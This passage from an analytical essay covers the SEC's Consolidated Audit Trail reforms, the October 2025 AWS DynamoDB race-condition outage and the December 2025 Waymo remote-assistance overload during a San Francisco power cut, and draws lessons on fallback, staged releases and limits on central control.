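The SEC and the exchanges have cut costs while keeping the main record. They moved older data to cheaper storage and relaxed the deadlines for linking orders, and the 2026 budget is down to about $156 million. Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* reports that further changes, which the exchanges proposed in December 2025, could save another $55 million to $73 million a year. The SEC approved amendments of this kind early in 2026, along with a spending cap. If all those savings came off the 2026 budget, the audit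 trail would cost $83 million to $101 million, still well above the original estimate.

### Watching people who are not suspects

The original plan required the trail to hold customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The American Securities Association, a trade group that has fought the trail in court, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and said it could attract foreign hackers and let the government monitor investors without a warrant.

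The SEC has gradually agreed to keep less personal information in the record. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it let them also leave out the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal details they already held. Regulators who want to identify the customer behind a code now have to ask the broker. This slows their investigations, but a thief who copied the database would get trading histories without names.

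SEC commissioner Hester Peirce argues that people have a basic right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*. Deleting names doesn't fully answer this objection, because the trail still records what every investor does, suspected or not, and the SEC can still attach a name by sending a request.

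Supporters can answer that spoofing is hard to suspect until someone has compared orders across exchanges, so a record started only after someone became suspicious would miss the evidence. Both arguments seem right to me, within limits, and no database design will satisfy both sides.

### Who pays and who decides

The exchanges own the trail jointly, and each has one vote on the committee that runs it. FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups of commonly owned exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers pay part of the cost but have no vote. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the law doesn't allow outsiders to vote on such committees.

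In July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the 2023 model for funding the audit trail. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the main reason was that the SEC hadn't adequately justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The exchanges used reserves to keep the trail running.

In March 2026 the SEC approved an interim model that splits the trail's cost for each trade equally among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Exchanges can't add a fee that passes their third directly to brokers, though they can still try to recover it through other fees. The American Securities Association and others challenged the model within days. A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to order the trail. In February the court agreed to keep that case on hold until mid-July.

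On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the SEC would repeal the 2012 rule, have brokers and exchanges send largely the same data straight to the SEC or an organisation it chooses, and pay for the system with money from Congress. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said this would make the trail "accountable in its governance and disciplined in its costs".

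Groups that had disagreed about much else support the proposal. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the present structure for insular decisions and cost overruns. The American Securities Association welcomed the proposal. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel had backed funding through Congress.

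Their best argument is that the agency deciding what to record would have to justify the cost. Investors would probably still pay, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which pass them on to brokers, who pass them on to customers. The change would also do little to answer Peirce's objection, since the government agency that uses the record to investigate people would hold all of it. The exchanges, which need the data to police their own markets, want a guarantee of equal access.

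The proposal would also require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two clocks that are off by that much in opposite directions differ by a tenth of a second, long enough for Knight to have made about 150 trades. Regulators could see all of those trades in the record without being sure which firm had acted first.

The public can comment until 25 January 2027. The exchanges and brokers will keep paying under the interim model until the SEC adopts a final rule, but the exchanges can bill brokers under that model only until the end of March 2028.

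## Failures of central control at Amazon and Waymo

Central control means that one system or team can see, stop or redirect the work of many automated parts. Knight Capital suffered from too little central control, but a central system can also fail, and everything that relies on it may then fail at once. In October 2025, automation at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, erased the network addresses of a database that many other services needed. Two months later, during a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless taxis sent a central team more requests than its staff could answer, and some cars waited in the road.

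### How Amazon's automation erased its own addresses

Programs connect to DynamoDB, the AWS database, by name. The Domain Name System (DNS) works like a phone book, turning the name into the numerical addresses of load balancers, which share incoming requests among many servers. AWS constantly adds and removes load balancers, and DynamoDB alone has hundreds of thousands of DNS records. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs that kept them up to date in Northern Virginia, its most popular region:

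- The Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan, listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get.
- The Enactor applied the plan by changing the DNS records. Three copies ran independently in separate parts of the region, so that the others could continue if one failed.

Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last plan applied. On the night of 19 October this check wasn't enough. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

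1. Enactor A takes plan 100, confirms that it is newer than plan 99 and starts work, but unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner writes plans 101 to 110.
3. Enactor B takes plan 110 and quickly applies it everywhere.
4. Enactor A finally reaches the region's main DynamoDB record and replaces plan 110 with plan 100.
5. Enactor B runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 110. This deletes plan 100, which is now in use, and all the addresses in the main record disappear.

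Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which two programs act. Like the heater with the late thermometer, Enactor A acted on information that was no longer correct. It would not have overwritten plan 110 if it had compared the plan numbers again when it made the change.

Deleting the active plan also left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply a new plan. The three Enactors protected well against a broken machine. If each is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three are down together only a millionth of the time. But they ran the same program and used the same records, so a fault in the program could disable all of them. This fault could occur only with more than one Enactor running.

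The addresses disappeared at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and engineers had traced the problem to the DNS records by 12:38 am. The outage had also disabled some of their tools, which they got working with temporary fixes by 1:15. They restored all the records by 2:25. heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the failure crippled the messaging service Signal for hours and interrupted Amazon's video and music streaming.

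### Why recovery took another twelve hours

The addresses were missing for two hours and 37 minutes, but AWS says the event ended at 2:20 pm, almost 12 hours after engineers restored them.

Much of the delay came from EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary registration that it renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept working normally, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a physical server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to restore the leases across the whole region. In what AWS calls "congestive collapse", the work took so long that attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue.

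A system can be busy and get nothing done. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program can restore 1,000 leases a minute, 50,000 have expired, and an attempt times out after 10 minutes. If the program works on all 50,000 at once, each needs 50 minutes, so every attempt times out. If it works on 5,000 at a time, each batch takes five minutes and all 50,000 leases are restored in 50 minutes.

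AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying other remedies, engineers began limiting incoming work at 4:14 am and restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

By then the program that sends network settings to new virtual servers also had a backlog, so some new servers started without a working connection. The system that checks the health of network load balancers put these servers into service too early, and its checks began to fail on healthy equipment. Other automation repeatedly removed that equipment after a failed check and put it back after a successful one. Because its measurements were wrong, this closed loop did more harm than having no loop, and engineers restored the lost capacity at 9:36 by turning off automatic removal.

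The outage also affected customers who had no database in Northern Virginia. Customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, couldn't use one type of login in any region until 1:20 am, because the software looked up user groups through Northern Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as designed, but it still locked out legitimate customers. The site could bypass the system that supplies account details if that system didn't respond, but the system returned invalid answers instead.

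SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that an hours-long failure in the same region four years earlier had also begun with DNS errors. AWS publishes summaries of its most serious failures, and in July 2026 the October outage was still the latest on the list.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes sent requests to a central remote assistance team to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment and hadn't yet adapted them to a much larger fleet.

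The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's passenger service, and from San Francisco's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the burning substation find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
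| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo blocks its way and delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and more than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some accounts misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stranded cars, but The Voice of San Francisco confirmed with Waymo that some of the roughly 800 cars had stopped more than once.

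Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Even if every long stop was at one of these, the cars got through about three-quarters of them without a two-minute wait. But a few cars stopped in bad places can cause a lot of disruption. The city counted seven incidents in which Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.

### When the requests outnumber the answers

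A central team is efficient because cars normally need help at different times, so a few people can cover a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February, for 3,000 cars. Waymo sets staffing from forecasts by city and time of day, according to its letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The power cut put hundreds of cars in the same unusual situation on the same evening, so many could need help at once.

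Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, it keeps up. If the rate jumps to 100, the queue grows by 40 a minute, and after ten minutes 400 requests are waiting. The next request will wait six minutes and 40 seconds for an answer. If the rate then falls back to 50, the queue shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another 40 minutes to clear. This may partly explain why complaints peaked after Waymo had suspended service.

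If each car can have only one request waiting at a time, the queue can't grow forever. But it levels off only when so many cars are stuck that few are left to send new requests.

Waiting cars can also create more work. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is hard if remote assistants treat each car as a separate case, because an assistant who answers requests in order may spend time on a car blocked by the one in front.

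Waymo's rule for dark traffic lights also differed from its usual practice. Waymo says in its letter that its cars ask for advice even when they can proceed confidently, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. But according to the filing, a car that had asked for confirmation at a dark junction waited for it. This was prior approval, level 5 on Sheridan's scale, and people could not give it in time once enough cars were in the queue.

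A second central team, the hotline for emergency services, also couldn't keep up with demand. City dispatchers called it 31 times for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. There had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers called five times during another emergency without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text.

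At a city hearing in March, one supervisor objected that some of the assistants work in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raises the same concern, partly because signals from abroad take longer to arrive. Distance doesn't explain the stoppages, because a signal takes about 250 milliseconds each way from abroad and 150 within the United States, while the stopped cars waited at least two minutes. There may still be good reasons to want local staff.

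Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". I think the software was partly at fault. The cars followed their rule correctly, but the rule depended on somebody always being free to answer.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also flag a power cut to cars in the affected region, so that they send fewer requests. In the invented example, cutting requests from 100 a minute to 50 would prevent the queue.

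This combines the strengths of the central system and the car. A single car at a dark junction can't tell whether one light has failed or a third of the city has lost power, but the central system can. The car can better see who is approaching the junction, the kind of local knowledge Hayek thought planners would lack. Waymo could have used the central system's information much sooner, since lights had been out for about five hours before the requests surged.

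Cars that make more decisions without confirmation will presumably make some mistakes that remote assistants would have prevented. But assistants make mistakes too. The Markey report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant.

According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo's representatives told the hearing that the company had also revised its response to power cuts and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but they couldn't say how many people it had added. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, lists hotline training and a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but notes that Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The city therefore has little basis for judging whether the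 changes are large enough.

### Why companies still centralise

Amazon's failure came from a fault shared by all its Enactors, so adding three more that ran the same program wouldn't have helped. Waymo had too few assistants when it needed them most. More assistants would have helped, but a team large enough for the worst evening of the year would have little to do on the others. A company that runs thousands of AI agents could face both problems. Agents based on one model may all make the same mistake, and a single broken tool could make them all ask for approval in the same minute.

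Even so, central control has large advantages, and both companies used it to recover. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the fault, which protected regions where nothing had yet gone wrong. Waymo improved every car by sending new software to the whole fleet, whereas a city can't retrain thousands of taxi drivers in a week. By Waymo's count, its cars have had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas.

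A single plan can also be safer than many small ones. AWS used one plan for the whole region because several DynamoDB addresses share the same load balancers. If a separate program managed each address, two of them might rely on the same spare capacity. The best response to these incidents is therefore to limit how far a central failure can spread, rather than to remove central control.

### Local fallback, staged changes and limits

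Local fallback lets each part continue safely when the centre is wrong, slow or unreachable. EC2's running servers had this because they didn't need the management program from minute to minute. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage prompted discussion about using several regions or leaving the public cloud. Paying for a second region all year to cover a few hours of failure is worthwhile for a hospital, but perhaps not for a music playlist.

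Choosing the fallback can be difficult because stopping, the safest choice for most software, can leave a car blocking an ambulance. Several robotaxi companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach a remote assistant in time. Waymo's cars could reach the team, but some waited at the junction for an answer. A better rule might be to cross as at a four-way stop if no answer comes within 30 seconds, or to find somewhere to park if crossing looks unsafe. Tesla (2026), a competitor, told the commission that its cars completed every ride that day. Those cars use driver assistance and have a person at the wheel, who is a very good but expensive local fallback.

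Releasing a change in stages can expose a fault while it affects only a few machines. Suppose a new version of the driving software causes one visible problem per 100 car-days. If 30 of 3,000 cars run it for three days, or 90 car-days, the company has about a 60% chance of seeing the problem at least once (1 − 0.99^90), and the other 2,970 cars are unaffected. But a trial in ordinary conditions wouldn't have shown what happens in a citywide power cut, and a few quiet days wouldn't have revealed a race condition that depends on rare timing. Companies have to create such conditions in tests, and AWS is building such a test for the recovery of server leases. Staging also delays good repairs, so an urgent fix may justify skipping some stages.

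Limits on the size of a single change are effective even when nobody has foreseen the fault. If AWS had prevented any single update from removing more than a fifth of a service's addresses, the clean-up couldn't have removed all of them. Knight Capital needed a similar limit on the positions its software could build up. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity each of its network load balancers can remove when health checks fail.

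Such a limit can also keep broken servers in use. Suppose an application has 100 servers and needs 60, and health checks report that 50 have failed. If the checks are wrong, removing all 50 overloads the rest, while a limit of 20 removals leaves 80 working servers. If the checks are right, the limit leaves 30 broken servers among the 80, and three in eight requests may fail until an engineer intervenes. The limit is still sensible if reports of so many simultaneous failures are more often caused by faulty checks than by faulty servers.

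AWS also plans to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue. Waymo could do something similar by refusing new trips in an area once the wait for an answer passes one minute. In the invented example, the wait reaches that limit after 90 seconds, whereas on 20 December Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged. Waymo told the hearing that it hadn't cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, which they could still do if Waymo refused only new trips.

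### Robotaxis and regulators since the power cut

Waymo refused to tell the commission how many stops there had been, claiming confidentiality, but disclosed the number three weeks later. San Francisco asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. In September, Commissioner Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed rules on permits, exemptions and airports but had no section on emergency planning. The proceeding remains open. The commission's staff had already approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August, after asking how the company protects riders during major disruptions. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that San Diego's transit agency objected to the expansion, citing the power cut. The staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles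 (DMV) oversees road safety.

The DMV went further in April, when it adopted new rules. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can now electronically order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. This could save dispatchers from waiting for someone to answer the phone. But the order will help only if the cars can move without waiting for an assistant. During the power cut, the city sent two messages asking companies to avoid a fire, and a Waymo still blocked a fire crew. For cases that need a conversation, a separate state law has required companies since July to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

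Waymo's cars have since got stuck in other conditions that affect many of them at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday. Remote advice can't recharge them. On 18 November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) described several cars causing jams on flooded streets during a storm.

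A week earlier, the DMV had banned Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of its cars had driven into the same active construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Three human drivers might also have made this mistake, but the DMV could learn little about drivers in Phoenix from one driver's error there. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped using freeways in every market where it had offered them, including those outside California.
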